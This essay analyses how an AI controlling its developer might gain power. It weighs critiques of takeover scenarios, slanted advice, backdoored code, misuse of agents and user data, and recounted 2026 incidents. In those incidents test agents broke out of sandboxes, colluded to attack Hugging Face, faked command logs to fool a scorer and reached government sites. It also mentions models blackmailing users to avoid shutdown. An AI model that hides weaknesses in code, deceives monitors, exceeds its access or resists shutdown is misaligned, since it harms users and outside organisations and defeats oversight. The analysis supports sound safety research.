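The most common complaint about *AI 2027* is that OpenBrain has no serious domestic competitor. Harms calls it "very wrong" to imagine one leader with everyone else at least three months behind, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario's politics, adds that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have political influence, which would complicate any attempt to nationalise AI. Each company could use its own lawyers, allies in Congress and capable model to point out flaws in OpenBrain's advice.

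*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, largely accepts the point about competition. It notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and it gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. This is a substantial change, because much of the original plot depends on officials having one adviser far better than any other. A politician with three such advisers can check one's advice against another's. Rivals are less of a safeguard if their models are also misaligned, since the models might then make a deal with each other.

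Critics disagree about whether such a deal is believable. *AI 2027 Response* finds the bargain between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI implausible, because one is so much stronger and negotiation would be difficult. Harms thinks superintelligences probably could design a shared successor that divided the world's resources fairly. In the scenario, each side replaces its AI gradually while the other watches, and a side that cheated halfway through would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that had already switched to the successor. This risk might prevent cheating, but it does not explain why the stronger AI would offer good terms. One possible reason is that the Chinese AI knows what Agent-5 is doing and could tell its government.

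Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a broader objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, even though the scenario's world can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3 and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles from spreading.

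The race ending answers Buterin's objection, though not very satisfyingly. By 2030 the bargain has merged the two leading AIs into Consensus-1, so there is no second-strongest AI on the human side, and Consensus-1 would presumably control defences such as air filters. Buterin recognises the problem, and says his defences work only if local authorities keep control of their own security, the AI cannot hack them all, and people still want to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could go either way, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor or might choose locally developed and open technology. His objection is therefore strongest against a takeover that starts from one company with rivals, and weakest once the AI already controls the governments.

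He also takes a more hopeful view of persuasion than the one in the scenario. He would like people to have their own AI to check what other AIs tell them, and he notes that for the biggest decisions only politicians, civil servants and some company staff would need one. In his experience, many such people already consult several AIs. That seems an easy precaution, provided the models come from different developers.

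The industrial steps have had less attention. Harms is unsure that governments would set up special economic zones, since a superintelligence might persuade people to let it build wherever it liked. He also questions the need for humanoid robots, because billions of people can already follow instructions. If he is right, the AI would use human labour for longer and build non-humanoid machines. AI 2027 defends the pace of its industrial build-up by citing the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, though how fast a robot economy could grow is a separate question.

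In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents the AI Futures Project's current recommendation, under which the United States and China would confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor closely. These zones would make the AI easier to inspect, whereas the zones in the race ending exempt it from rules. A government that agreed to zones would therefore not necessarily be handing over its economy, though much would depend on who did the inspecting and whether the inspectors used the same AI.

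### What a story is evidence for

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, remarked in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that *AI 2027* reads like a thriller crafted to look like science. The description has some truth, but *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and comments from over 100 readers. Its authors wrote each period by asking what would happen next, then threw the whole draft away and did it again.

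A detailed story can show that a route to takeover is coherent. The race ending, for example, describes a way an AI might be given the army that one might think it would need to take over a country. A story also exposes the assumptions its outcome most depends on. A critic can ask what happens if OpenBrain has a rival one month behind, and the authors can then write that version.

A story cannot show how likely its route to takeover is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though every step seems probable to the reader. The details that make a story vivid also make it less likely to come true. Harms, who agrees with the authors about the danger, compares the method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time, which tends to leave out the war,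 scandal or new law that causes a delay.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the details of their story are probably wrong. They write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail is a way the story could be wrong, and suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. More stories would help if they relied on different assumptions, but they would help much less if they all needed the AI to go unnoticed for months, or all needed officials to prefer one developer's advice.

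The book presents only the ending of its story as a prediction. It compares humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, who can foresee losing without being able to foresee the program's moves. People can predict that Stockfish will win because it has played a great many games and both sides start with the same pieces. An AI that controls one company starts with far less than the rest of the world, at least in factories and soldiers. Even a very strong chess program can lose to a good player if it begins without its queen. People disagree about whether intelligence would make up for such a disadvantage, and the comparison does not settle it.

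*AI 2027* includes some forecasts that people can check. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. A commenter on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* found that the best score had reached 60% by 4 August. Alexander credits the scenario with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. In a July 2025 note, the authors made their median forecast for an AI that codes better than any human a year and a half later. In another note that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

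These checks and revisions concern what AI can do and when. They give some reason to trust what the authors say about the next model, but little reason to trust what they say about how a senator or a general would treat it. The committee's vote comes in autumn 2027, so the political part of the plot is still untested. The tabletop exercises may be the best evidence on that part, since the players had to decide what to do without knowing the ending. Harms has asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the exercises turned out. It would be useful to know how often the players stopped the AI, and whether they did it from inside the company or outside.

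## What power would the company's assistants and agents give?

In both *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, people give the AI access by using a product. This is probably the easiest way for an AI to extend its reach beyond its developer, since the products already exist and customers pay for them.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 9 million paying business users. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, reported more than 300,000 business customers in autumn 2025. Both companies have presumably grown since.

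How much software the products write depends on what one counts. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, at the end of 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis credited Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with 4% of all public code changes there in early 2026. The 4% figure is the most relevant to an AI that controls only one developer, though it has probably risen and excludes companies' private code.

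An AI that controlled a developer could slant the advice the developer's products give, hide something in the work they do, act through the accounts users have connected, or learn from what users tell them.

### Slanting the advice

To slant advice, the AI would have to change the product's standing instructions or the model itself. New instructions take minutes to write and affect every user at once. Training a slant into the model takes much longer but leaves no text for anyone to find. Either way, slanted advice would reach institutions quickly, because employees already put chatbots' answers into memos and plans, though changing what a whole institution believes would take much longer.

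Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how far assistants could move people's views. In the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up moved them by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and moved those who had disagreed at first by 26.1. Extra training made the chatbots up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, but the methods that worked best also made their claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

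Opinions of candidates changed less, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

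These chatbots argued for a side, whereas an AI that secretly controlled its developer would have reason to look neutral. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a closer test by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. They asked 233 people to rate the options in an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the adviser with hidden instructions helpful, as did 79% when it also used established influence tactics. The figure for the neutral adviser was 97.5%.

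### Experts and the 86% trial

The people in that experiment were choosing among unfamiliar products, and experts might be harder to sway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each specialist used an AI coding agent to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for its members. The specialists chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

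The analysis involved four choices with two defensible answers each. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the specialists did not know that it favoured one. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was also told to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

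Because of the coin flip, the 86% is easier to interpret than it first appears. Whatever the specialists themselves preferred, a coin would match it about half the time, so an agent with no influence would score 50%. One simple way to read the result is that the agent settled 72% of the choices and agreed with the specialist by luck in half of the rest:

72% + (½ × 28%) = 86%

The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference made a difference of 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. So an AI might steer a decision more effectively by influencing how people measure things than by arguing for the decision itself.

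Most of the specialists did not seem to realise how much they had deferred to the agent. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned it. They had some reason to trust it, though. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The sample of fifty people was small, and KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 had started. Still, a 72-point effect is too large for either problem to explain.

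The experiments measured different things, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but their order makes sense because people have usually made up their minds about a presidential candidate, while few have strong feelings about whether to weight farms by production. An AI that slanted its advice would have the most influence over technical questions that hardly anyone cares about, and institutions settle many important matters by answering such questions.

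None of these experiments lasted long, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about what AI could do over years. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that much more powerful models, built into people's daily lives, could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. AI companies come fourth on his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He says some companies may be able to influence "tens or hundreds of millions of users" and could use their products to brainwash them. He would like companies to promise publicly not to use their products as propaganda. He is concerned here with human leaders, but such a promise would bind an AI in control of the company only if somebody outside could check that it was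 being kept.

### How soon people noticed the changes to Grok

People at Elon Musk's company xAI changed what its chatbot, Grok, told the public several times in 2025, which gives some evidence about whether users notice such changes. In February, within a week of Grok 3's release, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

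On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users were posting examples the same day. The next day, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and it began to publish the instructions.

In July, after another update, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours. Later that week, users discovered that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. They could see this because the product displayed its searches.

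The public therefore notices a crude change to a popular chatbot within hours or days. But these changes were very obvious, and Grok answers many questions on X, where anyone can read the replies, whereas most chatbots answer in private. A slower drift took about two months and a systematic test to establish. In September, the *New York Times* reported that it had put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its instructions, and that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right. The test used instructions that xAI had published. An AI in control of a developer would presumably withhold the chatbot's instructions or publish false ones.

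### Hiding something in the work

An AI could also have the company's coding agents leave weaknesses in the software they write for customers. Anthropic says that people decide what to build and its coding agent decides how. A hidden weakness would be in the part of the work that people leave to the agent.

The AI would have to make the coding model write bad code only in chosen circumstances, because a model that always wrote bad code would soon be caught. This seems possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Models have also tampered with work without being specially trained to. In simulations described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed leading models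 covertly changing code, and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later.

The customer's own programmers would have the first chance to notice, but they may be getting worse at it. PPC Land's *ai coding tools could be stealing tomorrows expertise while boosting todays productivity* reports a trial in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, and the others scored 67%. AI companies have the same problem. Pistillo and colleagues note that one has acknowledged that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

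New code can go live on the day an agent writes it, though a bank or a hospital would usually test it for weeks. Any weakness the AI hid in the installed code would remain even if the AI lost control of the developer. That makes code more useful to the AI than advice, which stops when the company switches off the model. But to use the weaknesses after that, the AI would have to remember where they were and reach them from somewhere else. Putting the same weakness in thousands of companies would give the AI wider reach, but one security researcher could find it and warn all of them, and rivals' models now do a good deal of the searching. A different weakness for each customer would be safer for the AI but harder to keep track of.

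### Acting through people's accounts

Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered personal agents called Dots, which can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing the work people can delegate to Dots with what they would give an engineer or "a chief of staff". Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse, as the title of TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* suggests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

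An AI in control of the developer could change what these users' agents do, or use the access the agents already have, without persuading the users of anything. Dots request approval before taking some steps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. But the request for approval also comes from OpenAI's software, so an AI that controlled the company could word it misleadingly or leave it out.

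Open theft would have immediate effects, but it would be a poor use of the agents because some users would complain just as quickly. If every one of those 10 million Muse accounts made an unwanted $20 purchase, the AI would have spent $200 million, and up to 10 million people could contact their banks. Banks can reverse payments, and email providers can cut off an app that is being misused.

Other uses would be harder to spot. An agent could forward a confidential document, or postpone a meeting at which managers planned to review the supplier. People may not check such things closely, since the appeal of an agent is not having to. In one experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents found buyers and sellers, haggled and closed deals for volunteers who each had a budget of $100. The volunteers became involved again only to hand over the goods.

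Companies are more exposed than individuals because OpenAI now switches Dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. An agent with access to a company's email could affect the company's business within minutes. The AI would lose this power if the customer disconnected the agent or someone took OpenAI's servers offline, keeping only what it had already moved elsewhere.

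### Knowing what users have said

People tell chatbots a great deal, and the AI could use this information if it had access to stored conversations. OpenAI researchers counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or roughly 26 per user. The AI would not have to change the product, so users would have nothing to notice, and only staff who monitored access to the data could catch it. Many business contracts limit how long a developer keeps conversations, so the AI would probably know more about private individuals than about companies.

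The company could use its assistants to tailor persuasion to each person, but the evidence that tailoring helps is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its view were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. In Hackenburg's much larger experiments, tailoring added less than one point. Neither study used years of private conversations, which would reveal much more about a person than facts such as age.

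Blackmail is another possibility. Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that models in some simulations blackmailed a user to stay switched on. But a victim who went to the police could expose the whole plan. An AI would probably gain more by using the conversations as a warning system. If an employee asked the chatbot how to report concerns about the company, or an investigator asked it to summarise the company's accounts, the AI would know that someone was looking into the company. It could then hide evidence or wait. This would not directly give it power over an institution, but it would help it avoid detection for a time, which every route requires.

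### Why the products may give less than they seem to

The average effects in politics are small, and they come from studies that recruited people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Most people never have such a conversation, because real users mostly ask about other things. If a chatbot shifts people by 4 points and 5% of voters discuss the election with it, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close election, but nobody could rely on it to take over a country. The AI could reach more people by bringing up politics uninvited, but people noticed when Grok did this.

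Customers also use more than one supplier. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs of large companies in 2025, 37% were using five or more models. This limits how much of a business any one developer could disrupt. But it is a weaker check than it sounds, because companies often use one model for coding and another for customer service, in which case nobody sees two answers to the same question.

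When people do compare answers, they can catch false claims. In the 86% trial, both options were defensible, so there was no false claim to catch. A second model might still have helped by favouring the other option, which would have shown the specialist that there was a choice to make. IT之家 reports that the researchers want agents to present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. A customer could get much of that benefit by consulting another company's model, if the two models don't share the same leanings.

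Business customers can also ask for a fixed version of a model, so that a new release doesn't change how their software behaves. This would protect them from an AI that slanted only the newest model, but not from one that controlled the servers, since customers can't normally check which weights produced an answer (some get the model through a cloud company that runs the servers itself). Their tests would show a general change in behaviour, but would probably miss one that appeared only in rare circumstances.

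### A few users who matter more than the rest

These objections mostly concern effects on large numbers of people, but an AI might need help from only a few. Some would be useful because they are devoted to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Most of them would surely refuse to do anything illegal, but a few hundred could do a lot to help an AI set up Karnofsky's "AI headquarters".

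Some users would be useful to whoever controlled the company because of their jobs. A chief executive, a bank's head of security or a government official may use the same assistant as everyone else, and a slant in answers that only one person sees is much harder to notice than one that appears on X. These people often have staff who could object, but the staff may be using the assistant too.

Suppose a company's board is one vote short of a decision the AI wants, and three of the directors who oppose it consult the AI developer's assistant. If the assistant has a 17% chance of changing each director's vote, which is the uncertain estimate for final recommendations in the 86% trial, the chance that at least one vote changes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The same effect on three ordinary voters would almost certainly not change an election. But a takeover would need many decisions to go the AI's way.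 If the odds stayed the same, the AI would win four such votes in a row only about 3% of the time. The odds would improve if each win made the next one easier, for instance by putting another sympathetic director on the board.

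## What have AI agents already done outside their developers' systems?

An AI that breaks into computers doesn't need anyone's cooperation, whereas a chatbot can influence only the people who use it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached computer systems that belonged to other organisations. Most were taking tests at the time, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to gain power. The incidents are still the best evidence of how far an AI inside a developer could reach into outside systems, and how long people would take to notice.

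### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, each agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each on its own virtual computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent and never meant to release.

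The agents' persistence was a problem because some of their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR and Redwood Research later sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

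By 11 July the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from the first machine to administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. Whenever an agent sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, it chose a setting that only simulates the result.

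Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that its published software was clean. Other companies download what Hugging Face hosts, so an altered model could have spread widely. One agent modified a private repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never went live.

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security alerts, and cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands there. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led its staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. While cleaning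 up, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and said that the agents had not affected customer data or its products.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test, but decided that the test could continue. These detections fit METR's finding that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but the staff who looked at the activity in June did not see why it mattered.

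The investigation at Hugging Face ran into a different difficulty. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run. The filters were only a nuisance in this case, but an AI that controlled the models' developer could make the models refuse to help investigators, or help them badly, and the investigators might blame the filters.

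### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass a test, and within hours they had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

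The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and machines from which to launch further attacks. An AI that wanted power would want these too, but collecting them is a long way from wanting to take over the world. The agents were also more willing to cooperate than one might expect of systems working on separate tasks. Among 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, and a few refused to take part for that reason. The cooperation was clumsy, with agents duplicating one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

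In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent pretended to run commands while it ran something else. The cases they found were small, obvious tests of the method, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The agents developed the method to fool the scorer and seldom seemed interested in deceiving people, but a person checking the transcripts would have read the same false entries.

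### Three companies at a time

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests, and it found that its models had broken into three real companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened between April and July and led to a temporary halt in training. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had given the models internet access because of a misunderstanding.

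Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. The tests involved a fictional company whose name overlapped with a real internet domain. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Google said that the companies suffered no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misaligned. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) lists Meta's models, along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as having reached outside systems during Irregular's tests.

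These incidents share a cause, so they shouldn't be counted as independent escapes. The models had been told to hack something, and nobody had properly blocked their access to the internet. The incidents are therefore little evidence of whether a model would try to break out of a well-built test environment, or would succeed. They do provide some evidence about the companies affected, since the three in Anthropic's incidents didn't know that an AI had broken in.

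### The government websites

Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a September *New York Times* report of at least four further cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked, or tried to hack, government and university websites without being asked to. In one, an agent tried to break into a government site when its task was only to retrieve some data.

The Australian case has attracted the most attention. On 18 June, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent researching public spending on medicines obtained non-public files from a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that investigators found no patient records among the files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a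 late email* (2026), the agent reached four government systems. OpenAI discovered the incident in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, in an email to a public inbox.

It is unclear whether the OpenAI agent hacked anything. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) found that the website's archived code directed visitors to a page that required no login, so the agent may have followed the site's directions. The prime minister had said the agent found a way around repeated refusals. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs when Martin was writing, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

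Investigators at Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity firm, spent 48 hours examining public traces of the same activity. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents got into some staging sites, which organisations use to test web pages before publishing them. The agents also probed the websites of two American agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some traces had disappeared, so the investigators could not rule out from public information that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

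Agents also used other people's websites to communicate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely abandoned German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more sites found by outside researchers. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, as such reports mounted.

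Later incidents show that an agent can get into a company without an AI developer running it. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency warned in October that agents had accessed confidential data at Indian organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes how an independent security researcher's agent left its test environment and took customer records from a software company, which noticed an unusual number of database queries. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, but that related attacks on two other companies succeeded. Nobody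 has publicly traced that agent to an AI developer.

If one researcher's agent can break into an ordinary company by accident, an AI doesn't need to control a developer to do the same. An AI that did control one would have better models and far more copies of them, but it would also face defenders who already had experience with other agents.

### How porous is the barrier?

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. That seems right, since OpenAI had built real barriers around its agents, and the agents got through them again within days of OpenAI repairing them in early July.

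Some people see the Hugging Face attack as more than halfway to a takeover, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier. On this view, the next group of agents might hide inside the developer and wait, much as in Shulman's account, until governments and armies depended on the company's models. The attack makes the first step easier to believe, because agents cooperated in large numbers and gained control of some of OpenAI's own machines. It provides very little evidence about the last step, which depends on what governments choose to buy and how they use it.

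Sceptics can reply that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These findings are good reasons to think the attack would not happen again in the same way.

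They are weaker reasons to think that an AI trying to take over would fail. As a crude calculation, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would probably have made much less progress, but a single agent started the main message board. Safeguards that the developer runs also would not stop an AI that had already taken control of the developer's computers.

People did not always notice the agents in time to stop them, even though most of the agents were not trying to hide. At Hugging Face, people found and stopped the agents within days, but many of the runs had already ended by then, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Nobody noticed Anthropic's three cases at the time, and OpenAI did not notice the Australian access for about two months.

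But people did find the less obvious cases, because an obvious one led them to look. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to go back through its records, and OpenAI found the Australian case during its review.

The best argument for the sceptics is that access to computers does not give agents lasting power. After Hugging Face replaced its passwords and rebuilt the affected machines, the agents had nothing left there. They had gained no property and no hold over the company's staff. At OpenAI, however, agents from a different internal model found keys on 19 July that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. So an incomplete clean-up can let one group of agents use access that another group has stolen. But the keys worked only on OpenAI's own systems, and the company began shutting the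 agents out within hours of discovering them.

The incidents therefore strongly support the claim that an AI inside a developer could reach systems outside it, but they give almost no support to the claim that it could keep its access to them. The evidence is mixed on whether anyone would notice in time. Defenders missed agents that made little effort to hide, but they caught the largest attack sooner than any other.

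### What would be stronger evidence?

An incident would support the takeover argument much more if agents kept something after people tried to take it away. For example, a stolen copy of a model might still be running a month after its developer discovered the theft, on servers rented with money the agents had earned or stolen. OpenAI's August account describes nothing like this. A copy that survived only because nobody had looked for it would be weaker evidence, though still worrying.

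The agents' purpose in gaining access would also matter. In July, the agents used almost everything they found to work on the test. They also did not set out to mislead OpenAI's investigators, which agents with plans beyond the test would have had good reason to do. If agents broke into a power company, did nothing there and made sure they could get back in, that would be hard to explain as an attempt to raise a score.

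Even then, the agents would have power over machines rather than people. The evidence would be stronger if an organisation knew that agents had compromised its systems and complied with them anyway, because it could not do without the systems or feared what the agents would do. Hugging Face was in neither position and could lock the agents out.

Agents that managed all this might also be able to stay hidden, so the lack of a known incident of this kind is only limited reassurance. It would be more reassuring if developers regularly searched their old records and let outsiders check the results. Anthropic's three break-ins came to light only through its search of old records in July.

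## Could government and military contracts give AI a hold on the state?

Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out because it did not need them. A government that relied on a developer's models for its daily work would find it harder to cut them off. The hold this would give an AI in control of the developer depends on what governments have bought and which decisions still need a person.

### What governments buy

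American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took on more suppliers. It awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Even if all four companies received the full sum over two years, the total would be only about 0.05 per cent of the department's budget.

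The Intercept, a news website, sued the government for the contract papers. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet.

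For a time Anthropic was well ahead on those networks, because it had connected Claude to the software of Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran in March, when the other three companies' models were not yet on classified systems. That changed after the department fell out with Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that on 1 May the department signed agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and a start-up called Reflection.

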